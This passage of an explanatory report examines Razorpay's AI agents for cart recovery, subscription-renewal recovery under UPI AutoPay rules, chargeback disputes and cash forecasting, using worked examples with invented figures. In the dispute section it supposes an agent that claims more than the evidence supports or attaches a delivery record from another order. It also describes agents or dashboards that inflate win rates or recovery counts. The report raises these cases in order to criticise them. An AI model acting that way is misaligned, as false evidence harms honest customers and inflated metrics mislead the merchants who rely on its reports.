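Razorpay did not name the journalists or regulators whose questions prompted these promises. No journalist or consumer group is known to have published a criticism of this agent, and the published concerns are about automated calling in general. *TRAI's Crackdown on Spam Calls and AI-Driven Telemarketing*, from the legal publisher Chambers, warns of "deceptive realism" from cloned voices and adaptive scripts, and of AI systems that hide who is really calling. TRAI's new declaration rule partly addresses the second concern, because the telecom provider should know who is behind a declared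 number.

*Spam and Unsolicited Commercial Communications as Vectors for Fraud, Impersonation, and Cybercrime* (2026), a submission to TRAI from the Gujarat-based Consumer Protection Association, argues that criminals use calls and texts to impersonate trusted institutions and steal passwords. Even an honest cart agent looks much like a scam, because it is an unfamiliar caller that knows what the customer was buying and sends them a link to pay. Razorpay's replies on consent and urgency do not solve this, and a cautious customer may do better to ignore the link and return to the shop's own website.

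It is also unclear from Razorpay's reply whether the agent tells customers they are talking to a machine. Razorpay's terms make the merchant responsible for disclosing this, but only where the law or the merchant's own privacy commitments require it. A merchant could have the agent say that it is a machine in the first sentence of every call.

### Recovered orders and extra orders

An order is "recovered" if the customer buys after the agent contacts them. A recovered order is "extra" only if the customer would not have come back on their own.

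The numbers in this example are invented. A shop has 2,000 abandoned carts, each with one pair of ₹2,000 headphones, and earns ₹600 on each full-price sale. It picks 1,000 of the customers at random for the agent to call and leaves the other 1,000 as a control group. The calls cost ₹8 each, and every customer who buys after a call gets the 10% discount. The headphones sell to 120 people in the called group and 80 in the control group.

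| | Called by the agent | Left alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Orders | 120 | 80 |
| Profit before discounts and calls | ₹72,000 | ₹48,000 |
| Discounts | ₹24,000 | ₹0 |
| Calls | ₹8,000 | ₹0 |
| Profit left | ₹40,000 | ₹48,000 |

The agent could report 120 recovered orders worth ₹216,000, but only about 40 of them happened because of the calls. Those 40 orders earn the shop ₹400 each after the discount, or ₹16,000 in total. The shop also gives a ₹200 discount to each of the roughly 80 buyers who would have paid full price, which costs it about ₹16,000. The calls cost another ₹8,000, so the shop ends up ₹8,000 worse off than if it had called nobody.

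Now suppose the agent asks why people left and gives the discount to only 30 of the 120 buyers, without losing any sales. Discounts fall to ₹6,000 and profit rises to ₹58,000, which is ₹10,000 better than leaving the customers alone. But if the agent's fee were ₹100 for each recovered order, the shop would pay ₹12,000 and end up ₹2,000 worse off than if it had done nothing.

The comparison is less certain than the table suggests, because with groups of this size, chance makes a difference of 40 orders consistent with a true effect of anywhere from about 14 to 66. A shop with 100 customers in each group would learn almost nothing if 12 bought in the group that got calls and 8 in the group that didn't. Razorpay is much better placed to run the test, because it could leave a random share of carts alone across many merchants and combine the results. It should count purchases over several weeks,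 since a call may only bring forward a sale that would have happened on payday. Even then, the test could miss customers who learn to abandon their carts on purpose because they expect a discount.

Razorpay has not published a recovery rate for the agent. Its product page describes what the agent does but gives no results, and the launch materials include no results from SuperU or Nugget.

Two related claims could be mistaken for evidence that the agent recovers abandoned purchases. ElevenLabs' account of its voice agents at Razorpay concerns conversations with merchants rather than shoppers. Amazon's *Razorpay launches Vulcan, India's first AI payments foundation model* credits Razorpay's checkout with helping to complete 100,000 to 200,000 more purchases a month by showing more shoppers their preferred UPI app. That improvement happens before a customer leaves, so it doesn't show whether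 the agent can bring them back.

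## Recovering failed subscription payments

Subscribers have already agreed to pay, so when a renewal fails, the merchant can retry the charge without involving the customer, which it can't do with an abandoned cart. Razorpay's Subscription Recovery Agent combines these retries with phone calls. Indian rules allow few retries, so much of the value the agent can add probably comes from the calls.

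### How a renewal works

A video service might charge ₹500 a month, which customers pay by card or through UPI AutoPay, the UPI feature for recurring payments. Both methods come under the RBI's *Digital Payments* (2026), a set of rules that replaced eight earlier circulars on 21 April.

The customer first registers a mandate and approves it with an extra security step, such as a UPI PIN or a one-time password. The mandate has an end date and covers either a fixed amount or a variable one, for which the customer can set a maximum. The first payment also needs the customer's approval, but entering one PIN can approve both. UPI AutoPay requires a charge at registration, so even a free trial starts with a token payment. The Dutch payments company Adyen tells merchants to charge ₹2, which it then refunds.

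At least 24 hours before each later debit, the customer's bank must send a notice with the merchant's name, the amount, and the date and time. The customer can opt out of that debit or the whole mandate. If they do nothing, the bank debits the money and sends a second notice.

The customer does not have to approve later debits of up to ₹15,000. RBI sets a higher limit of ₹1 lakh (₹100,000) for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. A customer whom a software company charges ₹18,000 once a year has to enter a PIN or password at every renewal.

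### Why renewals fail

Renewals often fail. The approval rate for AutoPay payments fell from about 50% in January 2024 to 30% in November 2025, according to NPCI data cited in The Mainstream's *UPI Autopay wins merchant trust on scale and cost*. Over the same period, monthly volume grew more than tenfold, to 1,272 million transactions. Salman SH (2025), in *UPI AutoPay's endless woes forcing an industry rethink*, reported failure rates of 55–90% across banks in August 2025. Yet Razorpay tells merchants that only around 20% of debits fail.

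Some of this gap may come from counting attempts instead of renewals. Suppose 63 of 100 renewals succeed at once and the other 37 fail four times each. Customers then pay 63% of their renewals, but banks approve only 63 of 211 attempts, or 30%. Even counted by renewal, the 37% failure rate is well above Razorpay's 20%. Razorpay may have better-off subscribers or define failure differently, but it gives no source for its figure.

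A retry can work if the cause is temporary. The most common temporary cause is a low balance, which the customer may top up on payday. A bank outage is another, and usually ends within hours.

Other failures will recur however often the merchant retries the payment. If the customer has revoked the mandate, the merchant no longer has permission to collect. If the bank has blocked the card, the customer needs another way to pay. An expired card needs replacing, but RBI now lets banks attach an existing mandate to the reissued card. This could prevent some of these failures without any action from the customer.

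NPCI's categories are too broad for deciding whether to retry a payment. It divides failures into technical declines, caused by faults in the payment system, and business declines. Dataful's *Year, Month and Bank wise UPI Autopay Registration Statistics* explains that business declines include both insufficient funds and closed accounts. A retry might succeed if the customer lacked funds but never if the account is closed, so the agent needs the specific failure code.

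The Mainstream reports that technical declines are only about 0.5% of AutoPay payments. It attributes low success rates mainly to insufficient balances, expired mandates, bank limits and customers' behaviour. A recovery agent therefore deals mostly with customers who are short of money or whose mandates have expired.

### Three retries

NPCI allows one attempt and up to three retries for each AutoPay debit. According to Mondaq, the attempt and any retries must take place before 10 a.m., between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., or after 9.30 p.m. IBS Intelligence says the limit applies to each billing cycle, while Paytm's *UPI Rules Changing from August 1* ties it to the mandate's sequence number. For a monthly subscription, these are probably the same.

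Business Standard reported that banks and payment companies had until 31 July 2025 to comply, and that NPCI can restrict or penalise those that do not. Republic World's *Morning UPI Failures* (2026) reported that NPCI began strictly enforcing the hours in May 2026, and warned that a loan instalment scheduled for 10.30 a.m. would now probably fail.

The notice rule slows retries further. In June 2026, Razorpay and the Merchant Payments Alliance of India, a group of businesses that accept digital payments, held meetings on AutoPay in Delhi and Mumbai. According to *Operationalising UPI Autopay Interoperability* (Guru, 2026), Razorpay confirmed at the meetings that the customer must receive a new 24-hour notice before every retry. So if a debit fails at 9 a.m. on Monday, the earliest retry is on Tuesday morning.

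Juspay, another Indian payments firm, instead retries an hour after a failure and then every three hours by default. It makes an exception for payments through Razorpay, PhonePe or Cashfree, because they require a notice first. Juspay's default can also schedule attempts when NPCI does not allow them, such as at noon and 6 p.m. after a failure at 8 a.m.

Razorpay's ordinary schedule already uses all three retries. According to Razorpay's *Payment Retries*, the company retries a failed UPI or card payment on each of the next three days and marks the subscription as "halted" if every attempt fails.

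A smarter system would still be limited to three UPI retries, but it could choose better days for them. Suppose a renewal fails on 28 May and the customer's salary arrives on 1 June. The fixed schedule uses up its retries on 29, 30 and 31 May, while a better schedule would save at least one for 1 or 2 June. But the system must send the notice a day before the retry, before it knows whether the salary has arrived. At the June meetings, "balance-aware retries" were still only an idea from the audience.

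Stripe, an American payments company, can retry failed payments much more freely in other countries. Its *Automate payment retries* explains that an AI model chooses retry times using signals such as how many devices have recently used a card. By default, Stripe makes up to eight retries in two weeks. It does not retry payments on cards issued in India, so its results elsewhere would be weak evidence of what the same technique could achieve there.

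Better routing may help a little. Until recently, every AutoPay debit had to go through the gateway that registered the mandate, even if that gateway was down. NPCI is changing this to let payment companies send a debit by another route. Razorpay expected most of the industry to be ready by September 2026, but Guru noted that merchants at the meetings were less sure about smaller banks. If technical declines really are about 0.5% of payments, rerouting can't recover much. It could recover more if some requests fail at the gateway and NPCI never counts them.

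### From failure code to phone call

When a debit fails, the agent should first read the failure code. Ordinary software can match codes to actions without a language model. Juspay already does this, retrying some failures, giving up at once on others, and checking with the gateway if the mandate appears to be revoked or paused.

Next, the agent must decide whether to wait for a retry or contact the customer. Waiting makes sense after an outage, because a call would bother someone whose payment will probably go through the next day. If the card has expired, the agent should contact the customer immediately. Razorpay charges the unpaid invoice automatically if the customer changes the card during the three days of retries. If the customer changes it after the subscription has halted, the merchant must collect the missed invoices itself, and Razorpay does not let merchants manually charge a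 domestic card.

Payments that fail because of a low balance are harder to recover. A customer who is short of ₹500 may not welcome a call about it, but the agent can use the call to find out when the customer expects to have the money, which is information that a retry system lacks. If a subscriber says "I get paid on Friday", the best time to retry is Friday evening or Saturday. Razorpay has not said whether the agent can reschedule a retry after such a call.

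The agent calls in English or Hindi, using synthetic voices from ElevenLabs. This excludes many subscribers who are more comfortable in other languages, such as Tamil or Bengali. The rules on consent and misleading pressure for abandoned-cart calls also apply here.

Finally, the agent needs to give the customer a way to pay. A one-time payment link settles this month's bill but does not repair the mandate, so next month's renewal will fail too if the card has expired. The customer could instead change the payment method on Razorpay's page, where a card customer can switch to another card, UPI or a bank-account mandate, but a UPI customer can switch only to a card. A UPI customer who revoked the mandate by accident and has no suitable card would probably have to start a new subscription.

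Customers can also end up paying twice, for example by link on Tuesday evening and again through the automatic retry on Wednesday. Razorpay describes sending a WhatsApp payment link after the retries have failed, which avoids this problem but delays contact by three days. An agent that sends links earlier would have to cancel the remaining retries as soon as the customer pays.

Razorpay has disclosed very little about how the agent handles retries. On its product page, Razorpay promises "smarter retry logic" without explaining it. At the March launch event, the company also introduced the Intelligent Retry Engine, a beta product that Razorpay says lets merchants choose the timing themselves, from templates or their own rules. It is not clear whether the agent uses this engine, has a separate predictive model, or follows the ordinary schedule and concentrates on the calls. Nor has Razorpay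 said whether the agent uses Vulcan, the payments model that *India's first AI-powered payments foundation model launched by Razorpay* (Gupta, 2026) covered in August.

A merchant would want to know what data determine the timing, how long the agent can delay a retry, and how many times it calls. The merchant should also ask whether Razorpay has compared the agent with the fixed schedule on randomly chosen customers.

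### An example with 1,000 failed renewals

All the numbers in this example are invented. The video service has 1,000 failed renewals of ₹500 each: 600 from low balances, 40 from bank outages, 120 from expired or blocked cards and 240 from revoked mandates.

Under the fixed schedule, which Razorpay already uses without the agent, it retries the payment on each of the next three days and emails the customer a link for changing the card. The retries recover all 40 payments that failed because of outages and 220 of those that failed because of low balances. Another 40 customers replace their cards after reading the email, so the service collects 300 renewals in total.

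Now suppose the agent makes the same number of retries but spaces them around likely paydays. It recovers 60 more of the payments that failed because of low balances. It then calls the 640 customers who still have not paid, and one in four answers. Among those who answer, 32 of the 80 with low balances pay, along with 10 of the 20 with card problems and 6 of the 60 who revoked their mandates.

| Cause of failure | Failed renewals | Paid: fixed retries | Paid: better-timed retries | Paid: better-timed retries and calls |
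|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low balance | 600 | 220 | 280 | 312 |
| Bank outage | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Expired or blocked card | 120 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Revoked mandate | 240 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 360 | 408 |

The agent collects 108 more renewals than the fixed schedule, worth ₹54,000, and its calls cost ₹5,120 at ₹8 each. This looks like a good deal, but as with abandoned carts, the agent's dashboard could overstate the benefit by showing all 408 recoveries instead of just the additional 108. Some of the 48 people who paid after a call might also have paid without one.

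The gain from timing is the least certain part because it depends on how many customers receive money soon after the fixed schedule ends. If most renewals fall on the 1st of the month, just as salaries arrive, the fixed retries already cover the best days and the 60 extra payments could disappear. A merchant might get the same benefit for free by moving its billing date.

The agent reads the failure codes, which lets it skip 1,080 pointless retries on the 360 card and mandate failures. It can then contact customers with card problems on the first day, though reading the codes recovers no money directly.

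### Published results

Razorpay advertises "8% More Debit Collections with Intelligent Retries" for its UPI AutoPay product. The figure is the closest Razorpay has come to publishing a recovery rate, but it is not specific to the agent, and Razorpay gives no baseline, sample or period.

The meaning of the 8% depends heavily on the baseline. If 20% of debits fail, as Razorpay says, the 1,000 failures in the example would come from 5,000 renewals, of which 4,000 succeeded at the first attempt. Collecting 8% more than those 4,000 means recovering 320 failures, which is plausible and close to what the fixed schedule achieves in the example. Collecting 8% more than the fixed schedule's 4,300 would mean recovering 644 failures, more than all those caused by low balances and outages combined. Razorpay is therefore more likely to be comparing its retries with no retries, or with a weak schedule.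 If so, the 8% is mostly evidence for the undisputed point that retrying works.

ElevenLabs has published figures for calls but not for recovered subscriptions. Its *Razorpay scales outbound merchant engagement with ElevenAgents* reports more than 35,000 calls in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, of which close to 28% connected. These calls went to merchants, who may be more willing than film subscribers to answer an unknown number, so the subscription recovery agent's connection rate could be lower. ElevenLabs also mentions an "improved reactivation rate" but gives no number.

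Stripe describes its retry system more fully than Razorpay does, but doesn't include a recovery rate in its documentation. Juspay explains its rules but doesn't measure their effect. Merchants therefore have no published results from Razorpay, Stripe or Juspay that they could use to estimate how many failed renewals the agent will recover.

### Customers who meant to cancel

Customers often end a subscription by revoking the mandate, though a revocation may also be a mistake. Razorpay says that close to 18% of active subscribers cancel their mandates, "often impulsively", but offers no evidence about their motives. A merchant that believes most cancellations are impulsive will see them as errors to correct.

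Confusion between subscriptions and mandates makes it worse. Cancelling a subscription with the merchant does not cancel the UPI mandate, but many customers think it does, and Guru attributes a large share of customers' disputes to this misunderstanding. A customer who cancels the mandate in a UPI app may also think the subscription is over, while the merchant's system still records a subscriber with a failed payment. The agent could then call to recover a payment from someone who believes they have already cancelled.

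In February 2026, the RBI asked NPCI to examine a rise in complaints about wrong recurring debits and difficulty cancelling mandates, according to Angel One's *RBI Asks NPCI To Review Rise in UPI Autopay Debit Complaints* (2026). The RBI requires banks to let customers withdraw a mandate at any time.

When a customer tries to cancel a mandate in their UPI app, Razorpay's AutoPay product lets the merchant try to keep them by offering a discount, a pause or another way to pay "before the mandate is cancelled". The offer is harmless if the customer can ignore it and cancel with the next tap, but it becomes an obstacle if they must first answer a message or speak to an agent. Guru reported that presenters at the June meetings acknowledged the tension between easy cancellation and last-minute offers but did not resolve it.

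Razorpay bans subscription traps, which make it hard to cancel. Its agents must also respect opt-outs, but opting out of calls is different from cancelling. If a subscriber says "I don't want this any more", the agent should end the subscription or send a link that does so, but Razorpay has not said that its agents can do either. An agent that only stops calling could leave the mandate active, and the customer would be charged again next month.

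Merchants have a financial reason to keep calling. In the example, the 240 calls to people who had revoked their mandates cost ₹1,920 and bring in six payments, or ₹3,000. Those six customers would be worth ₹36,000 if they stayed for a year. The same calls reach 54 people who decline, some of whom may complain or warn others about the service. A merchant could avoid most of this risk by excluding revoked mandates from calls and sending one message that confirms the cancellation and includes a link to restart. Customers who revoked by accident could still return, and the rest would not have to explain their decision to an AI agent.

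## Responding to payment disputes

Customers can dispute a charge through their bank, for example when a shop bills them for a subscription they thought they had cancelled. Razorpay's Dispute Responder, which the company also calls the Dispute Expert, prepares the shop's reply and argues its side. The customer's bank decides the dispute, or the payment network does if the case goes far enough.

### From complaint to decision

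Suppose a customer buys the ₹2,000 headphones by card and tells their bank that the headphones never arrived. If the bank thinks the complaint has merit under the card network's rules, it provisionally returns the money to the customer and raises a chargeback. The notice goes through the network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the acquiring bank, which handles card payments for the shop. The acquiring bank notifies Razorpay, which notifies the shop.

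The shop's evidence goes back along the same route. According to Razorpay's *What is a Chargeback?*, Razorpay checks the evidence before passing it on, but the customer's bank decides whether it is good enough. If it is, the bank takes back the provisional credit and the shop gets its money. If not, the bank can start a second round, called pre-arbitration, and then go to arbitration, where a network committee makes a final ruling.

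| Stage | Merchant's time to respond | Who decides | Network fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargeback | 3 business days | Customer's bank | None |
| Pre-arbitration | 2 business days | Customer's bank | Visa $0.75, Mastercard $15, none for RuPay or UPI |
| Arbitration | 1 business day | Network's committee, or NPCI for UPI | Visa $600, Mastercard $675, RuPay ₹3,000, UPI ₹500 and ₹3,000 plus tax |

A merchant who loses at arbitration pays the fee as well as the disputed amount. Visa's fee is ₹54,000 at an assumed ₹90 to the dollar, which is 27 times the price of a ₹2,000 pair of headphones. A small shop should almost never go to arbitration over one order, and an agent should not take it there automatically. Razorpay has not said whether its agent handles the later stages of a dispute.

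The first deadline is also shorter than those of some other payment companies. Adyen allows 18 days for Visa disputes in most countries, and PhonePe, an Indian payments company, gives merchants seven working days for UPI disputes. Razorpay needs time to check documents and forward them, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an owner who is away for three working days could miss the deadline and lose the dispute.

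Razorpay's documents conflict on when a disputed amount leaves the merchant's account. The chargeback guide says Razorpay deducts it at the start and returns it if the merchant wins, while the developer documentation says Razorpay deducts nothing unless the merchant loses. A shop with little cash should ask which applies, since Razorpay's *Submit Evidence* says the bank decides 15 to 30 days after the shop responds.

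For UPI disputes, NPCI's *UPI Dispute Redressal Mechanism* tells customers to complain in the payment app, then to the app's partner bank, then to their own bank, and then to NPCI. After that, they can go to an ombudsman. The customer's bank raises any chargeback through NPCI's dispute system, and the merchant's bank must accept or contest it.

NPCI's system declines the eleventh chargeback from the same account, or the sixth between the same payer and payee. NPCI's *Addendum to OC-184 Modification in UPI chargeback rules and procedures* (2025) exempted fraud cases from these limits. Since July 2025, a bank that considers a declined complaint genuine can raise it anyway. The merchant's bank then has 15 calendar days to respond and is treated as accepting the chargeback if it doesn't, according to the NPCI circular that TaxGuru (2025) reproduced. An agent therefore shouldn't treat a customer's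 long record of disputes as proof of dishonesty.

In February 2025, NPCI began automatically accepting or rejecting certain UPI chargebacks based on banks' records of whether they had credited or returned the money (Mishra, 2025). These records can show whether a payment went through, but not whether a parcel arrived.

The customer's bank gives each dispute a reason code, and the merchant's evidence has to address that particular complaint. A record that the customer entered their UPI PIN is good evidence against a claim that they never made the payment, but it is irrelevant if the complaint is a missing parcel. Proof of delivery doesn't help if the customer says the goods arrived broken. "Goods not received" is code 1064 for UPI and for RuPay, India's domestic card network. Mastercard's code 4853 also covers defective or misdescribed goods, so the agent has to read the details of the dispute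 as well as the code.

### What the agent does

The Dispute Responder starts when a chargeback notice arrives. Razorpay says the agent gathers evidence from the merchant's connected systems and estimates the probability of winning. It then submits a response or sends the merchant a draft to approve.

For the headphones, Razorpay's records should contain the payment, the reason code, the deadline and any refund. Shopify should have the order and the delivery address, and Shiprocket should have the parcel's tracking history. The agent has to confirm that all three sets of records are for the same purchase, which is harder if the customer has ordered twice in a month.

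Automating this tedious work may be the agent's greatest benefit. Razorpay suggests that fighting a chargeback takes three hours. Few owners would spend that long on a ₹2,000 dispute they might lose anyway, so many small disputes probably go unanswered. An agent that does the work in minutes makes them worth contesting, even if its arguments are no better than the owner's.

The probability score is harder to assess because Razorpay has not explained how it calculates the score. It could come from a statistical model trained on the results of past disputes, or from a language model that produces "70%" based only on a general impression of the file. Merchants could test either kind of score by collecting the disputes scored at 70% and checking whether they won about seven in ten.

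The agent may send the response through the same interface that Razorpay offers to merchants' own software. According to Razorpay's *Contest a Dispute*, a response must include at least one document and can include an explanation of up to 1,000 characters. The software labels each document by type, such as shipping proof or a refund confirmation, and can contest part of the amount. It must mark the response "submit", or Razorpay saves it as a draft.

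Razorpay does not automatically submit these drafts. This could hurt merchants who set the agent to hold each response for review, which is usually a sensible way to start. If the owner misses the WhatsApp message for three business days, the shop could lose a case that the agent had fully prepared. Merchants should ask what happens to an unapproved draft when the deadline arrives.

### A parcel that never arrived

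Suppose this time the customer paid for the headphones by UPI, and Razorpay sends the shop a chargeback with code 1064 on Monday. The shop has until Thursday to respond. Razorpay suggests three kinds of evidence for this code: proof of delivery, the customer's enquiries about the order, and the shop's refund and delivery terms.

The agent finds an invoice, but this only proves what the customer ordered, and the tracking number only proves that a courier took the parcel. The useful record is the courier's confirmation that it delivered the parcel to the customer's address on 28 May, especially if it includes a location and a signature. A message from the customer on 29 May asking how to pair the headphones with a phone would be better still.

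Razorpay asks for email correspondence as evidence, and specifically excludes WhatsApp, for two of its own reason codes, including one for merchants who do not answer customers. A shop that talks to all its customers on WhatsApp may therefore have a full record of a conversation but be unable to use it for those codes.

Stripe has published the best data on which evidence works. In *Analyzing the evidence that helps businesses win “product not received” disputes*, Strubel and Chandy compared the win rates of evidence files from one million disputes over 16 weeks. For physical goods, files with delivery confirmation won 27 percentage points more often than files without it. A map of where the courier scanned the parcel added another 15 points, and a signature added two more. Evidence sent while the parcel was still in transit added only two points.

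These are correlations, so attaching a delivery confirmation would not necessarily raise a shop's chances by 27 points. Merchants who have one are more likely to have delivered the goods, and they may also keep better records. But the ranking makes sense, because a bank can check a courier's scan more easily than a shop's assurances.

Strubel and Chandy advise merchants to wait for delivery before responding if the deadline allows, and note that most merchants have 20 days or more to respond. A Razorpay merchant with three business days to respond often can't wait. If the parcel is due on Saturday and the response is due on Thursday, the agent should send proof that the customer agreed at checkout to Saturday delivery.

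The shop should accept the loss if it never sent the headphones, or if the courier lost them, returned them or took them to the wrong address. Contesting would waste money and insult a customer who is right. But if the shop has already refunded the customer, it should contest with proof of the refund, or it may pay twice.

An agent needs an explicit step for deciding whether to contest or accept a dispute. OpenAI's *Automating Dispute Management with Agents SDK and Stripe API* (2025), a demonstration for developers, uses one agent to check whether the order shipped. If it did not, a second agent accepts the dispute. If it did, a third gathers evidence. This rule is too crude for real use, since couriers lose parcels that shops have shipped, but it does let the merchant concede. Razorpay describes an agent that "fights chargebacks the moment they land" and does not mention when it would recommend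 accepting one.

### Testing the "higher win-rate"

Razorpay promised a higher win rate at launch but gives no figure on its product page, where it says only that the agent uses "optimized evidence to maximize dispute win rates". PhonePe tells merchants that they win about a third of disputes on average, but doesn't explain how it calculated this, so even the ordinary win rate is uncertain.

A higher win rate would not necessarily help merchants, because an agent can raise it by contesting fewer cases. In an invented example, a shop has 100 disputes of ₹2,000 each. It would win 24 of the 30 with strong evidence, 16 of the 40 with fair evidence, and three of the 30 with weak evidence. Each response costs ₹250 in agent fees and staff time.

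| | Strong cases only | Strong and fair cases | All cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disputes contested | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Disputes won | 24 | 40 | 43 |
| Win rate | 80% | 57% | 43% |
| Money recovered | ₹48,000 | ₹80,000 | ₹86,000 |
| Cost of responding | ₹7,500 | ₹17,500 | ₹25,000 |
| Money left after costs | ₹40,500 | ₹62,500 | ₹61,000 |

The shop ends up ₹22,000 worse off with the agent that has an 80% win rate than with the one that has a 57% win rate. Better results can even come with a lower win rate. If the shop used to contest only its 20 easiest cases and won 14, its win rate was 70%. An agent that contests 70 cases and wins 40 lowers the rate to 57% but recovers nearly three times as much money.

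A better measure is the money recovered across all disputes, including those the merchant accepted or missed, minus the agent's fees, staff time and any network fees. Merchants should count a case only once it is final, because the customer's bank can reopen a chargeback that the merchant has won. Losing a single arbitration at Visa's rates would cancel out most of the ₹62,500.

A simple win rate calculated from Razorpay's records could mislead a merchant. Razorpay marks a dispute as "lost" when the merchant accepts a valid complaint, according to Razorpay's *Disputes*, so accepting valid complaints lowers the share of closed disputes won. Counting only contested disputes avoids this problem, but the rate then rises when difficult disputes go uncontested. To measure the agent's own effect, Razorpay would need a randomised comparison like the one for abandoned carts.

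Maximizing recovery can also lead a merchant to contest valid complaints. In the example, contesting a weak case brings in ₹200 on average and costs ₹250, so the shop earns more by not contesting those cases. If a cheaper agent cut the cost to ₹100, contesting everything would be most profitable, even though some of those 30 customers are telling the truth. The merchant should remove complaints it knows to be valid before calculating anything.

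### Stripe's Smart Disputes

Stripe sells a similar product, Smart Disputes, and has published more about how it works. Smart Disputes assembles evidence from the payment, from Stripe's data on the same device or email address at other businesses, and from anything the merchant adds. According to Stripe's *Set up and configure Smart Disputes*, if a merchant supplies a tracking number, the product automatically adds the courier's delivery history. Stripe also marks some disputes as needing more evidence and others as unavailable, which means Smart Disputes can't contest them.

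Stripe and Razorpay differ most clearly when the merchant doesn't respond to a dispute. Stripe's Smart Disputes submits a response just before the deadline if it has enough evidence, whereas Razorpay's review-first setting holds the response until the merchant approves it. Stripe's approach prevents losses from neglected disputes, which Stripe estimates at $1.3 billion across its merchants in 2025. But some of those merchants may not have responded because the customer was right, and an automatic response would contest those complaints too.

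The products' pricing may also give their providers different incentives. Stripe charges 30% when Smart Disputes wins a case, according to its talk *Turning disputes into recovered revenue*, which gives it a reason to pursue cases it can win. A merchant who contests a dispute and loses can also owe a $15 fee, but Stripe waives this when its model predicts a reasonable chance of winning. If the provider of a Razorpay agent charges for each dispute handled, it earns the same from a hopeless case as from a strong one, and the merchant has to decide which disputes are worth the fee.

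Smart Disputes covers only card payments, which would be a serious gap for an Indian shop that takes most of its money by UPI. Razorpay has not listed which payment methods its agent covers.

Stripe has published several results, although none with a proper method:

- Users recovered 18% more revenue on average.
- Merchants who added the evidence that Stripe's AI recommended won three times as often as those who did not.
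- Vimeo and Squarespace recovered 13% more chargebacks.
- GitHub Sponsors, a service for funding software developers, saved 20 hours a month.

The threefold difference is the least convincing measure of the product. A merchant can add proof of delivery only if the parcel arrived, so merchants who follow the recommendation already have stronger cases. The 13% figure, from Stripe's *Save time and money on disputes*, is more believable because it is modest. If it is a relative increase, a merchant that used to recover 30 chargebacks in 100 would now recover about 34. But Stripe chose which customers to feature and did not say how it estimated what they would have recovered without the product.

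GitHub Sponsors rarely contested disputes before using Stripe's Smart Disputes because of the time involved. Any improvement was therefore measured from a low starting point, and a small Indian shop may start from a similar one. Razorpay has published no results for the Dispute Responder, so Stripe's figures are the nearest available evidence, though they come from a different product on different payment systems.

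### False evidence and valid complaints

A language model can claim more in a dispute response than the evidence supports. Suppose Shiprocket's record for the headphones reads "left with security desk", and the agent writes that the customer received the parcel. Razorpay's automatic checks could easily miss the error because the amount is correct, the agent has permission to respond and the sentence sounds reasonable. The agent could also attach a genuine delivery record from the customer's previous order, which would look even more convincing.

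Razorpay reviews evidence before sending it to the acquiring bank, but it has not said whether a person checks the evidence against the courier's records. The customer's bank may not catch a mistake either. Ishan Virk, who leads Stripe's disputes products, said in the company's talk that banks increasingly use software to read evidence files, while merchants build agents to write them. A false sentence in the evidence could therefore decide a case without anyone reading it.

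The safest design would give the model little freedom over facts. Ordinary software can copy the order number, address, delivery date and recipient's name directly from the records, while the model chooses the documents and explains them. Each statement in the explanation should cite an attached document. A merchant could then check those four details in the draft against the courier's original record in about a minute.

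An honest customer can lose a dispute even when the shop's evidence is accurate. Couriers sometimes mark a parcel as delivered when they have left it at the wrong door or never delivered it. The shop would then have a delivery confirmation, and the agent would probably give the case a high score, because the score predicts whether the bank will accept the evidence, not whether the customer has the headphones. A more persuasive agent would make honest customers more likely to lose these disputes.

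The customer also has less help than the merchant. NPCI's online complaint form limits the description to 500 characters, although the customer's bank may accept a longer one. The merchant gets 1,000 characters for its explanation, can attach as many documents as it likes, and has an agent to assemble them.

The agent could reduce this risk by also looking for evidence against the merchant. An unanswered email asking where the order is, a courier scan two kilometres from the address, or several complaints about the same delivery route should lower its confidence in the merchant's case. It should put any such evidence at the top of the draft, so the merchant sees it before approving the response. If nobody signed for the parcel, the merchant could also call the customer before responding, since three business days is enough time for a call.

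## Forecasting a merchant's cash

Razorpay's Cashflow Forecaster is meant to warn merchants before slow settlements leave them short of money. According to Razorpay, it predicts a merchant's cash position three to seven days ahead and warns of payroll risk, shortfalls and failed payouts (payments the merchant makes, such as to staff or suppliers). Razorpay describes only warnings, so the agent probably doesn't move money itself. The main danger is that a merchant relies on a wrong forecast.

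In its 2026 catalogue, Razorpay also mentions a daily digest of "unified balances, payroll checks, and shortfall alerts". The company printed this text under two unrelated developer tools, but in the same sentence it promises to predict cash three to seven days ahead, so the text almost certainly describes the forecaster.

In June 2026, Razorpay launched a similar product with a confusingly similar name, Cashflow Insights, in beta for customers of RazorpayX, its business banking service. It shows account balances, incoming payments and how long current funds will last. The catalogue also lists a "Cashflow Insights Agent" under Agent Studio, so a merchant should check which product is on offer.

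### When the money arrives

By default, Razorpay settles a domestic payment by 9 p.m. on the second working day after capturing it. International payments take seven working days, and Razorpay may hold back part of the money as a reserve. The schedule can vary with the type of business and its risk, so the agent needs the merchant's actual schedule.

Razorpay does not count Sundays, bank holidays, or the second and fourth Saturdays of the month as working days, according to its settlement FAQ. A sale on the Thursday before a second Saturday therefore settles on Monday. If Monday is a bank holiday, the money arrives on Tuesday, five days after the customer paid.

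Refunds can also delay the settlement of other payments. In an example in Razorpay's *About Settlements*, payments of ₹500, ₹300 and ₹200 are due to settle, but a ₹100 refund has reduced the available balance to ₹900. Razorpay settles the first two payments and moves the third to the next day. The guide gives the total of the first two as ₹900, but it is ₹800, so the ₹100 refund cuts that day's settlement by ₹200. Razorpay's November 2026 revision of the guide omits this rule, so merchants should check whether it still applies.

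### What the forecast needs

Razorpay holds some of the records needed to forecast a merchant's cash because it processes the merchant's payments. Others are in the merchant's bank account or accounting software, which the agent can reach only through a connector or another Razorpay product.

| Input | What Razorpay can see without a bank or accounting connector |
|---|---|
| Opening balance | Nothing, unless the merchant banks through RazorpayX |
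| Pending settlements | All those due from Razorpay |
| Refunds | Those already made through Razorpay |
| Chargebacks | Those the bank has already raised |
| Payroll | Nothing, unless the merchant uses Razorpay's payroll service |
| Supplier payments | Only payouts already set up in RazorpayX |

Razorpay has a good view of money coming in from online sales, but may know very little about money going out. It also can't see sales through another payment company, or cash a courier has collected at the door but not yet passed on.

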